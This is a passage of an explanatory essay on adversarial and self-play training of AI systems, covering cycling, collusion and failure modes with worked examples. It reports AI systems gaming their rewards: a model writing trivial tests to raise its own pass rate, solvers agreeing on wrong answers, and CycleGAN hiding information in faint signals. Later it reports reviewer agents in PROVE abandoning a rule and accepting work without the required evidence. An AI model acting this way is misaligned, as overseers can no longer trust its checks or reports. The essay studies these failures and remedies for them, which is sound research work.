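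A perfect adversary would prevent this cycling, both here and in the GAN that moved between four clusters. If the penalty must lie between −1 and 1, the worst it can do to the chatbot is |x|, which is lowest at the ideal length.

### The same circle in a GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built almost the same contest out of a generative adversarial network. In their "Dirac-GAN", every real example is the number 0. The generator always produces a single number θ, and the discriminator scores any number by multiplying it by a slope ψ. The loss is

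$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0)$$

where f depends on the type of GAN. If f(t) = t, this is the game with xy. For the usual GAN loss, f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), Mescheder and colleagues proved that the distance from equilibrium stays constant in continuous time and grows with every simultaneous step, whatever the step size. When the two networks took turns, they circled the equilibrium and showed no sign of converging.

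Even a generator that starts on the right number may not stay there. If the discriminator's slope isn't already zero, nothing in its training objective flattens it, and the slope pushes the generator away.

Earlier work proved that GANs converge when training starts near equilibrium, if the real and generated data are spread smoothly over the whole space of possible examples. Photographs occupy only a thin slice of that space, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. The discriminator can become no less accurate on real images even while its score slopes steeply away from that slice. Mescheder and colleagues therefore consider the Dirac-GAN typical of real training.

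Their remedy makes the discriminator pay for its slope, by subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the quantity it maximises. In the game with xy, this changes the adversary's step to

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,(x_t-\gamma y_t)$$

so the penalty on length fades unless overlong answers sustain it. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, a contest that starts at x = 1 and y = 0 ends up within 0.01 of the equilibrium after 100 steps. For real networks, the remedy penalises a discriminator whose output changes sharply around real images. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training then converges if the steps are small enough, the generator is able to match the real data and training starts close enough to the equilibrium. They have no such guarantee for distant starting points. On large collections of photographs, ordinary training soon led to mode collapse, while training with this remedy was stable.

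The remedy suits GANs because a discriminator facing a perfect generator has nothing left to correct, but in reward hacking the adversary may need to keep correcting a flaw in the original reward. If that reward gives the chatbot a bonus of c for each unit of length, the loss becomes xy − cx. Without the remedy, the equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = c, where the penalty cancels the bonus. With the remedy, the adversary stops adjusting only when x = γy, so the two sides settle at x = γc. If c is 0.5 and γ is 1, the answers stay half a unit too long. A smaller γ reduces this excess length, but the two sides take longer to settle.

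### Strength and cycles

Neither side of the game with xy ever gets better at it, whereas a Go program that trains against itself clearly does. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every game of the kind they studied is a sum of these two extremes. Let φ(v, w) be the payoff to player v against player w. Then

$$\phi(v,w)=\big[f(v)-f(w)\big]+c(v,w)$$

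The part in brackets is transitive. It works like a rating system in which the player with the higher rating f wins, where f(v) is v's average payoff against everyone. The remainder c is cyclic, so each player's gains against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others.

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, have ratings of 1, 0 and −1. The cyclic part gives A an extra k points against B, B an extra k against C, and C an extra k against A. A then beats B by 1 + k, B beats C by the same margin, and A's margin over C is 2 − k. If k is 1, A beats both of the others. If k is 3, C beats A by a point and the results are non-transitive. The ratings are the same in both cases, and so is a league table of average margins.

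Self-play works when the transitive part of a game dominates. A program that learns to beat its predecessor then has a higher rating, so it also beats all earlier versions. When the cyclic part dominates, a program that learns to beat its predecessor may start losing to some older version. Balduzzi and colleagues give a purely cyclic example, the "disc game", in which players are points on a disc and each one beats those less than half a turn away in one direction. Training each player to beat the last one only moves it round the disc.

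The theorem assumes a symmetric game, in which both players choose from the same options. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude GANs for this reason, and most contests between a learner and an adversary are asymmetric too. One way round this is to treat each learner and adversary as a team and have two teams play each other twice, swapping roles for the second game.

### Do cycles fade as players improve?

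Cycles would matter less if they occurred mainly among weak players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy have this structure. In their picture, height on the spinning top represents a player's strength, and the width at that height represents the amount of cycling among players of that strength. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the best players.

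The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, using strategies that the rules allow but nobody would play. Each strategy first encodes its own identification number in the order in which it places stones on its half of the board. It reads the opponent's number in the same way, then checks a list to see whether it should win or lose. The list can contain any pattern of results, including an enormous cycle.

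To examine the rest of the shape, they sampled about 1,000 players for most of the games they studied by running standard search methods at different strengths. The spinning top appeared in all nine real games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. *JiangJun* (2023), which presents a program for Chinese chess, reports the same shape in more than 10,000 records of online games.

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning with groups of players. They started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the group with one that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, but large enough groups reached the strongest strategies in almost all of the real games. In the disc game, groups of every size cycled.

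The best evidence against the hypothesis also comes from Go. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beats superhuman KataGo but loses to amateurs. Samples of human players and general-purpose search programs are unlikely to include such a player, because it is good only at beating one opponent.

Even if the hypothesis holds for most popular games, it may not hold for adversarial training. Czarnecki and colleagues found that Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists study but few people play, does not have the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, two players divide a fixed number of coins among several areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. Stronger play requires mixing more strategies, so the shape widens as play improves instead of narrowing to a point. A model with limited capacity to resist many kinds of attack seems closer to a Blotto player than to a chess player.

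### Training against the past

Training against an opponent's whole history can reduce cycling. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, two players' average strategies can become hard to exploit while their latest strategies keep cycling. Suppose both players start with rock, then choose the best response to the other's past moves, switching to a new move whenever it is as good as the current one. They play paper twice, then scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on forever. After 100 rounds, the best opponent for their average strategy would win only 0.01 points a round. But their latest strategy is always a single move, so an opponent who plays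 the move that beats it would win a full point a round.

Developers usually release the latest version of a model. To benefit from the guarantee, they would have to keep every version and choose one at random each time the model is used. Choosing at random would still offer less protection than it does in rock-paper-scissors, because an attacker can often keep trying until a vulnerable version comes up.

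Another option is to average the versions into a single model. This would work in the game with xy, where x averages zero, the ideal length, over a full lap. But that depends on the loss being proportional to x. A neural network's output isn't proportional to its weights, so a network with the average weights of 100 versions won't necessarily behave like a random choice among them.

### Choosing the opponents

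Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned fictitious play into one member of a larger family, policy-space response oracles. Each player has a growing collection of policies, and training repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy against every opposing policy, and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, which gives the probability of using each of its policies.
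3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the collections.

The methods differ mainly in the second step. If all the weight goes on the opponent's latest policy, each side simply chases the other, which can lead to cycles. Equal weights on all past policies give fictitious play. If the mixture is an equilibrium of the table, the method is called double oracle, and it is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the full game when there are two players, finitely many strategies and exact best responses. But it may have to add every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Reinforcement learning also finds only approximate best responses, so an exploit that it misses never enters the table.

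Lanctot and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game of laser tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam. They trained pairs of players side by side in the ordinary way, then paired players from different runs. Although the runs differed only in their random starting points, the players' combined reward fell sharply because each player had adapted to the partner it trained with. The table compares this drop with the drop for policies trained by a parallel version of the new method.

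| Map | Ordinary training | New method, full mixture | New method, latest policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Small 3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Small 4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Training against a mixture helped on every map, even when Lanctot and colleagues kept only the latest policy. The full mixture did better than the latest policy alone on two maps and worse on the third. None of the new opponents had trained to exploit these players, so the results measure performance against unfamiliar opponents, not against the worst possible one.

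The method did less well by that stricter standard. In Leduc poker, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, it reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but levelled off at a higher level of exploitability, though it won more against weak, fixed opponents.

Balduzzi and colleagues identified another limitation. Once the collection contains an equilibrium mixture, no new policy can beat that mixture, so training stops improving the collection even if it lacks many useful strategies. Their alternative trains each policy in the mixture only against those it already beats or ties with, because training rock to beat paper, for example, would make it more like scissors and reduce the collection's variety. This method produced stronger collections than the alternatives in Blotto and a related game. The researchers warn that if every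 policy has its own weakness, the method may produce many specialists, each able to exploit only one opponent. Still, variety seems to matter. According to *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), algorithms that fail to find diverse policies get trapped in local cycles that opponents can easily exploit.

### Programs that evolve against each other

Adaptive opponents had an early success with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved these networks by keeping and varying those that did best on test lists. The networks soon sorted most of the lists, so the tests no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones. The search also tended to stop at local maxima, networks that no small change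 improves.

Hillis therefore let the test lists evolve as well, as parasites that did well when the networks failed to sort them. This kept the search from getting stuck. The task suited an adversary because anyone can check whether a list is in order, so a parasite could succeed only by exposing a real fault.

Parasites can also be too successful. If they defeat every network, all the networks get the same score, so selection can't favor the better ones. Researchers call this disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports that making parasites less harsh can help when evolving sorting networks. Wu and colleagues slowed down the discriminator in their music experiment for a similar reason.

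*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured both progress and cycling. It used a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A program can overwrite its opponent's instructions, copy itself elsewhere or search for its opponent before attacking. The last program still running wins.

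As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Between them, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3 percent of the human ones. But the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 percent, because it had specialised in beating its one opponent.

They then let the opponents change. In each round, the system evolved a new champion against the champions of the last K rounds, with K ranging from 1 to 10. They ran this from 96 different starting programs and tested every champion against 317 human-written programs. A champion's generality, their term for the share of these programs it could beat or tie, rose over the rounds for every value of K.

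They also counted cycles, defined as sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Raising K from 1 to 10 cut the number of cycles by 77 percent. The runs with K = 1 therefore contained many cycles, even though their champions were becoming more general. Ratings were rising, but the cyclic part was still large enough to reverse some individual results.

Two features of the design affect how much we can credit the longer history. A champion that beats all its predecessors can't form a cycle with any two of them, so training against the last ten champions almost directly rewards avoiding cycles. The runs with K = 1 also made some use of the past, because every round started its search from all the earlier champions. A method that kept only the latest program might have made less progress.

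The human programs were a fixed test, written without knowledge of the champions. Kumar and colleagues did not freeze a finished champion and evolve a new program to beat it, so the champions' rising generality doesn't show that they became harder to exploit.

### When the target moves

Two sides can also go back and forth without a rock-paper-scissors relation. Some methods for improving language models pair a Questioner, which writes problems, with a Solver, which answers them. The Questioner earns the most reward for problems that the Solver gets right half the time, so the game is not zero-sum. In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) showed how a sensible step by the Questioner can become a mistake as the Solver improves.

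In their simplified model, a Solver of ability a answers a problem of difficulty d correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Suppose the Solver's ability is 0 and the problems have difficulty 0.5. The Solver gets 38 percent right, so the Questioner learns to write easier ones. But if the Solver's ability meanwhile rises to 1, the Solver would get 62 percent of the old problems right, and the Questioner should have made them harder. Fan and colleagues proved that a small step by the Questioner always backfires when the Solver's ability rises above the current difficulty. If the Solver's ability rose only to 0.3, the old problems would still be too hard, and the step would help.

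Fan and colleagues then reran R-Zero, an existing method of this type, and looked for the same effect. The third Questioner wrote harder problems than the second, the fourth wrote problems that every Solver found easier, and the fifth wrote harder ones again. On average, Solvers correctly answered 44 percent of the problems from their matching Questioners, with no trend towards the intended 50 percent. The result fits the theory, but it comes from one run of one method.

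Fan and colleagues' own method removes the moving target by training the two models one after the other. The Questioner trains first, while a frozen Solver estimates the difficulty of its problems. The real Solver then trains on the finished problems, from easy to hard. This raised scores by an average of 10.9 points across three base models and nine benchmarks, a larger gain than R-Zero's. They also changed how the Solver gets its answer key, by letting a copy of the model read the source document behind each problem. The gain therefore can't all be credited to the fixed target, but it evidently didn't require a target that responded to the learner.

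### A table of every checkpoint

Fan and colleagues detected the swings by testing every Solver on every Questioner's problems. Developers can detect cycling between a learner and an adversary in the same way if they save a copy of each, called a checkpoint, after every round. The invented figures below show the percentage of attacks that succeed. Each adversary trained against the learner with the same number, and each learner after the first trained against the previous adversary.

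| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Adversary 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Learner 2 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Learner 3 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 40 |
| Learner 4 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 90 |

A training log would record only the contests that took place during training. It might show Adversary 1 reaching a 90 percent success rate against Learner 1, Learner 2 cutting this to 10 percent, Adversary 2 getting back to 90, and so on. The log could be identical whether the two sides were going round in circles or the learner was steadily closing off one kind of attack after another.

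In the bottom left corner of the table, Adversary 1 succeeds 90 percent of the time against Learner 4, so the learner has lost its first defence and is vulnerable to the same attack again. If the learner had kept its defences, every figure below the diagonal would be low. Filling in the table takes extra work, since 50 checkpoints on each side make 2,500 pairings, but developers can run far fewer tests by trying a sample of old adversaries against the latest learner.

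A table without cycles is weaker evidence, because it contains only the strategies that training found. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a player that seems worse than another may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was stronger. The table for KataGo's nine rounds in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* looks like steady progress, with both sides generally beating their earlier opponents, yet a new adversary found a ring attack that worked.

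## How the two sides come to help each other

A learner and an adversary that cycle through the same strategies are still opposing each other. Premise 5 assumes that they stay opposed. This is guaranteed in a strictly zero-sum game, because one side's gain is always the other's loss and no arrangement can leave both better off.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) started with a zero-sum game in which one language model played two roles. As Challenger it wrote instructions, and as Solver it answered them. A reward model scored the answers. The Solver received the score as its reward, and the Challenger received the negative of that score. In some runs, the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when code clearly didn't help.

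Kuba and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the original model rate each exchange for quality, and they added this rating to both sides' rewards. If V is the average score of the answers to an instruction and Q is their average rating, the Solver earns V + Q on average and the Challenger earns −V + Q. Together they earn

$$(V+Q)+(-V+Q)=2Q$$

The two roles still compete over V, but both now gain from anything the frozen model scores too highly. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, so the bonus seems to have solved the problem they added it for. The zero-sum version had prevented collusion but had not protected the goal, because neither role's reward depended on whether the answers were useful.

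Joint gains can come from a bonus for valid or sensible output, or from shared weights. When one model plays both roles, each update for one role also changes the other, and the reward lost on a weak attack can be offset because the defence scores well. Joint gains can also come from a judge that both sides can satisfy. *Co-evolutionary Learning* (Sklar, Blair and Pollack, 1998) describes a software tutor that depends on its students' evaluations. The tutor can avoid difficult topics and entertain the students, and they can give it good evaluations in return.

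Sklar and colleagues say that even programs that play zero-sum games can reach such a "silent pact" by trading easy wins or playing for draws. The training may not be zero-sum even though each game is. For example, if training changes only the player that lost, two programs that draw every game will stay unchanged. Sklar and colleagues suggest that backgammon programs avoided this problem partly because backgammon has no draws and the dice sometimes let a weak player beat a strong one.

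### Collusion, disengagement and collapse

Three failures can look alike because the learner stops improving in all of them. In collusion, both sides earn high rewards without serving the real goal. In disengagement, one side is too strong for either side to learn from the results, as when parasites defeat every sorting network. In collapse, the outputs degenerate, as when the Challenger and Solver produced nonsense. Collusion and disengagement can both end in collapse.

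If the tutor is rewarded when the student answers correctly, it may stick to familiar material, and both sides will do well while the student learns nothing new. If it is rewarded for wrong answers instead, it may ask questions far beyond the student's ability. Easier questions would help with the second problem but make the first one worse.

Researchers who evolved competing programs met these problems early. Ficici and Pollack (1998), in *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning*, discussed "mediocre stable states", in which both sides stop improving while still poor at the task. They studied a game in which some programs generate strings of symbols and others try to predict the next symbol. A generator did well if a friendly group of predictors could predict its string and a hostile group could not. A generator facing only friendly predictors could succeed by repeating one symbol forever,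 and one facing only hostile predictors could succeed by being too complicated for any of them to learn. Ficici and Pollack found that small changes to the game determined whether an arms race occurred.

*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites earlier work on the difficulty of finding a balance in which neither side collapses and both keep innovating. It also cites a 2019 experiment in which mixing cooperation and competition led to greater growth in complexity. Some shared interest between the two sides can therefore be useful, which is one reason designers don't insist on zero-sum rewards.

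A well-known case of two networks helping each other is CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image. One network turns aerial photographs into street maps, and the other turns maps into photographs. Each trains against a discriminator, as in any GAN. The two networks also share a penalty that grows with the difference between the original photograph and the one rebuilt from its map. A street map omits most of what a photograph shows, so the rebuilt photograph should lack much of the original detail.

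Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the detail reappeared anyway. In one example, the reconstructed photograph had the original pattern of dark dots on a roof, although the map showed the area as plain grey. The first network had encoded the information in the map as variations too faint for people to notice, and the second had learned to decode it. This required no intent, because the shared penalty rewarded any faint trace that the second network could use, and the discriminator did not penalise the traces enough to stop them.

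### Tasks that nobody can do

An adversary that sets tasks can disengage without any help from the learner. If it is rewarded whenever the learner fails, its best strategy is to set impossible tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called PAIRED to address this.

PAIRED trains an adversary that designs an environment, such as a maze, and two agents that try to solve it. One agent is the learner, and the other, the antagonist, is on the adversary's side. The adversary's reward is the regret, roughly the antagonist's score minus the learner's. The invented scores below show how this changes the adversary's incentives.

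| Maze | Antagonist's score | Learner's score | Reward if failure pays | Reward if regret pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long winding path | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded for regret builds a winding path to the goal, because the antagonist has to be able to solve the maze, whereas one rewarded for the learner's failure walls off the goal. Once the learner masters the path, the adversary no longer earns reward for it and has to find something harder. In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the adversary rewarded for failure built mazes the learner couldn't solve, while the mazes from PAIRED, which rewards regret, became more complex as the learner improved.

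Regret only reveals weaknesses that the antagonist doesn't share, though. If both agents overlook the same kind of route, mazes that depend on it produce no regret, so the adversary isn't rewarded for building them. The shared blind spot therefore persists, even though the adversary's side and the learner are still strictly opposed.

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, checked each task to screen out impossible ones. Their language model plays both a proposer, which starts from a known answer and uses a search tool to write a hard question about it, and a solver, which searches for the answer. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, so it could win by writing questions that are wrong. To prevent this, the solver first has to answer each question using only the documents the proposer found. If it can't, the question is discarded.

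The proposer could game this check too. Suppose it finds five biographies and writes the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A solver given only those five documents can answer easily, but one that has to search an entire encyclopedia has almost no chance. Lu and colleagues therefore mixed unrelated documents into the check, so that such a question is likely to fail.

Self-play helped little without the check. On three sets of general questions, the model averaged 48.2 percent before training, 49.5 percent after self-play without the check, and 58.5 percent with it. Adding four unrelated documents raised the average to 60.0 percent, but adding seven lowered it to 57.8 percent.

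Lu and colleagues also froze one role at a time. Across seven sets of questions, the model scored 41.5 percent before training, 44.2 percent when only the solver learned, 41.7 percent when only the proposer learned and 49.5 percent when both did. The solver's success rate against the frozen proposer soon levelled off near 90 percent, and its scores on questions from outside the game began to fall. An adapting opponent helped here, but the frozen proposer was untrained, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fixed set of questions from a fully trained proposer would have worked as well.

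### One model that writes code and tests

Developers often train models to write programs by rewarding them when the programs pass tests. Good tests are scarce, so several groups have let the model write its own. A model that writes both the code and the tests can raise its pass rate by writing better code or easier tests.

To see how sharing a model creates a joint gain, suppose all the tests are valid and let p be the share that the code passes. The coder's reward is p. The tester's reward is half a point for validity plus half the share of tests that the code fails, or ½ + ½(1 − p).

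| Tests | Pass rate p | Coder earns | Tester earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Demanding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A separate tester gains 0.3 in reward by choosing demanding tests, but a single model that collects both rewards loses 0.3 by doing so. Training would therefore push the single model towards trivial tests. This depends on how training assigns credit. If it credits each test only with the tester's reward, sharing a model doesn't by itself make trivial tests more rewarding.

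Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, used these same rewards in their simplest case but gave the two jobs to separate models. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The coder writes several solutions to a problem.
2. The tester reads each solution and writes sets of five tests aimed at its weaknesses. Each test consists of an input and a predicted output.
3. Software runs every test on a reference solution that is known to be correct. It discards tests that crash or repeat others, and replaces wrong predictions with the true output.
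4. The coder's solutions run against the new tests and against a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier solutions to the problem failed. The coder's reward is the average of the two pass rates.
5. New failures go into the Mistake Book, and tests that the solutions now pass come out.

Half of the tester's reward is for valid tests with correct predictions, and the other half grows when the new tests are harder for the code than the stored ones. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only validity, the tester settled on trivial tests. When they rewarded only difficulty, it found hard tests by chance without learning to write them reliably, and training became unstable.

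In one example, the coder had to find sets of three numbers in a list, and its program mishandled repeated sets. The program passed all the human-written tests and the untrained tester's tests, but the trained tester caught the error with lists full of repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on three standard benchmarks. In the self-play column, one model wrote both the code and the tests, but it wrote the tests without seeing the code.

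| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Fixed human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 did best at every model size, but its lead over fixed tests was never more than about one point. Removing the tester's access to the code had a larger effect, lowering the smallest model's score from 56.95 to 55.00, below the result with fixed tests. Without the Mistake Book, the score fell to 55.78. The book is an incomplete record because a test is removed as soon as the code passes it, even though the same bug could come back later.

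Wang and colleagues hid the code from the self-play baseline to guard against collusion, so they did not measure how much a shared model with full access would collude. Their results support giving the tester access to the code, and using separate models is one way to make that safer.

Code-A1 also provides some of the missing evidence on whether an adversary has to keep adapting. A new copy of the smallest model, trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished tester, scored 56.75, which was 0.2 points less than the model that had trained against the changing tester. At this size, a static objective that an adversary had helped to build therefore gave about 70 percent of Code-A1's advantage over human-written tests.

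Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, kept a single model for both jobs and changed the reward for tests. They point out that a reward based on pass rates favours tests that every program passes, since such tests are easy to write and never reject correct code. Their method, CoVer, instead rewards tests that separate better programs from worse ones.

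For each problem, the model writes 16 programs, and CoVer grades each one by the share of existing reference tests it passes. The reward for a new test is the mutual information between its results and these grades:

$$I=\sum_{e,v}P(e,v)\log\frac{P(e,v)}{P(e)\,P(v)}$$

Here e is pass or fail, v is a grade, and P is how often each value or combination occurs among the programs. Suppose two programs have perfect grades and two have poor ones. A test that all four pass gives no information about the grades, so I is zero. A test that only the good programs pass gives I = 1, with a base-2 logarithm. A test that only the bad programs pass would also give 1, so CoVer sets the reward to zero when better programs tend to fail.

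CoVer also removes tests that repeat another test's input or produce the same pattern of passes and failures. Otherwise, a few common inputs would dominate the model's training as a tester.

The coder's reward comes entirely from the reference tests, so easy tests from the tester can't raise it. This means the coder and tester can't both gain from easy tests, even though they share all their weights. The drawback is that every training problem needs at least one reference test, just as Code-A1 needs a reference solution.

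On five benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 30.18 percent before training and 35.94 percent after training with CoVer. Training the coder on the reference tests alone gave 33.51 percent. When Nunez and Najafirad kept the tester but rewarded it for any test that all correct programs passed, the average was 33.91 percent. That 0.40-point gain is smaller than the 0.61-point difference between two independent runs of CoVer, so a tester with this reward may have been no better than no tester. CoVer and Code-A1 were evaluated on different benchmarks with different starting models, so we can't tell from these scores which design is better.

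### Filtering the tasks

Code-A1 and *Search Self-play* both check each task before the learner trains on it. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a check matters more than the rewards. They used one 4-billion-parameter model as both the proposer, which writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver, which predicts what the program will print.

They varied three parts of the set-up:

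- **The solver's reward.** The solver writes 16 answers to each task. In some runs, an answer earned reward if it matched the output from actually running the program. In others, it earned the share of the 16 answers that agreed with it, right or wrong.
- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earned more when the solver failed. Some runs judged failure by the program's actual output, and others by the output that the proposer itself claimed.
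- **The filter.** When it was on, a task entered training only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When it was off, every task in a readable format entered.

The table gives the share of correct predictions on separate test problems. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on a second task, described below.

| Filter | Solver rewarded for | Proposer judged by | Python | Second task |
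|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct answers | Actual output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Actual output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Correct answers | Actual output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Correct answers | Its own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Actual output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every combination learned Python well with the filter on, even when neither reward used the true answers. Without the filter, they all ended near zero, far below where the model had started.

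Solvers rewarded for agreement among their answers learned to agree on wrong ones. If 12 of the 16 answers to a problem are the same wrong number and the other four are correct, each wrong answer earns 0.75 and each correct one earns 0.25. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, until all 16 agree and earn the full reward. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its accuracy was close to 0.

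The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. When actual outputs determined that rate, an accuracy near zero would have given the proposer nearly full reward too. Both sides could therefore earn almost the maximum reward while the solver got almost everything wrong. This is collusion in the strict sense, though nothing in the experiment suggests that the model planned it.

Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed in a different way. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python stores a set, which can change between runs. Nobody can predict such output reliably, so the solver failed, as an agent does in a maze whose goal is walled off. The reward still compared answers with real outputs, but the solver no longer learned anything from it.

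Pu and colleagues used the second task to find out which of these failures came from Python's quirks. They invented a small language with two whole-number variables and 15 operations, such as addition and "greater than". The model could not have seen the language, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. Solvers that trained for agreement without the filter still fell below their starting accuracy, so that failure doesn't require ambiguous outputs. Solvers that trained for correct answers stayed close to their starting accuracy, presumably because the proposer could no longer write ambiguous tasks.

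The filter may have been useful for these solvers, although Pu and colleagues consider it redundant because the language guarantees a single answer. The three runs with the filter improved to between 0.60 and 0.63, while the two correct-answer solvers without it learned little or nothing.

Without the filter, the agreement solver collapsed faster on Python when the proposer had access to actual outputs than when it relied on its own claims, which is surprising because more ground truth should help. Pu and colleagues explain that the better-informed proposer concentrated on clean, well-formed programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge, and the solver's reward didn't depend on whether those answers were correct. This effect requires a solver that is rewarded for agreement. The same pair of rewards worked well with the filter on.

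The results for the invented language support this finding less. The run whose proposer had access to actual outputs ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18, so the collapse was milder with access. The safer conclusion is that giving the proposer ground truth can't make up for leaving it out of the solver's reward.

Using the rewards that relied on no true answers, Pu and colleagues also made the filter leak by admitting a fixed share of the tasks it should have rejected. A leak of 5 percent widened the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, but lowered test accuracy only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 percent, but fell to 0.004 at 40 percent. That collapse did not show in a broader average that included other kinds of coding problem, which was still slightly above its level before training and dropped below it only at 70 percent.

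A strict filter can also leave the solver with too few new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the old ones. Loosening the filter didn't help. When Pu and colleagues introduced a 5 percent leak after 150 steps of strict filtering, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict.

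They conclude that developers should worry about what enters training before how to reward it. This is convincing for tasks that a computer can check by running them twice and comparing the results. Requests for advice or a story have no equivalent test, and if a model judged them instead, the proposer would have to satisfy that model too.

### Reviewers who stop asking for evidence

Accurate feedback can also lead two systems to collude. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of AI agents that check each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, the agents complete a task, exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But the logs run to thousands of characters, and in the main version of the game an agent can send only about 1,000, so the rules require both agents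 to reject every time.

After each episode, the game awards 10 points for every verdict that matched the truth about the work. Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p. Without the log, a reviewer can expect

$$\text{accept: } 10p \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } 10(1-p)$$

from its verdict, so accepting pays better whenever p is above one half. In this game the agents solved about 87 percent of their tasks. A reviewer who accepts everything therefore averages 8.7 points, and one who follows the rule averages 1.3 and hears most of the time that its verdict was wrong.

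The agents' weights did not change during the game, but they remembered earlier episodes and wrote private notes after each one, which gradually led them to abandon the rule. Neither agent accepted without the log in the first episode. Over all ten episodes, however, both agents in a Qwen3.6-27B pair accepted without it in 65 percent of episodes. This differs from collusion that training produces, but training on the same points would reward the same behaviour.

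An obvious remedy is a larger penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it isn't, while rejecting earns −1 and 1 respectively. Accepting without the log still pays better if

$$p-(1-p)(1+\lambda)\;>\;(1-p)-p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

As the agents become more reliable, it takes a larger penalty λ to give them a reason to check each other. For rejecting to be worthwhile, λ has to exceed about 11.4 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95, and 196 at p = 0.99.

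Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whether or not the work is correct, so the value of p no longer affects the choice. With the log, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Software decides whether the log arrived by comparing it with the messages, so neither agent can dispute the result. The agents also earned a separate reward for solving their own tasks, because they got worse at those tasks in an otherwise identical run without it.

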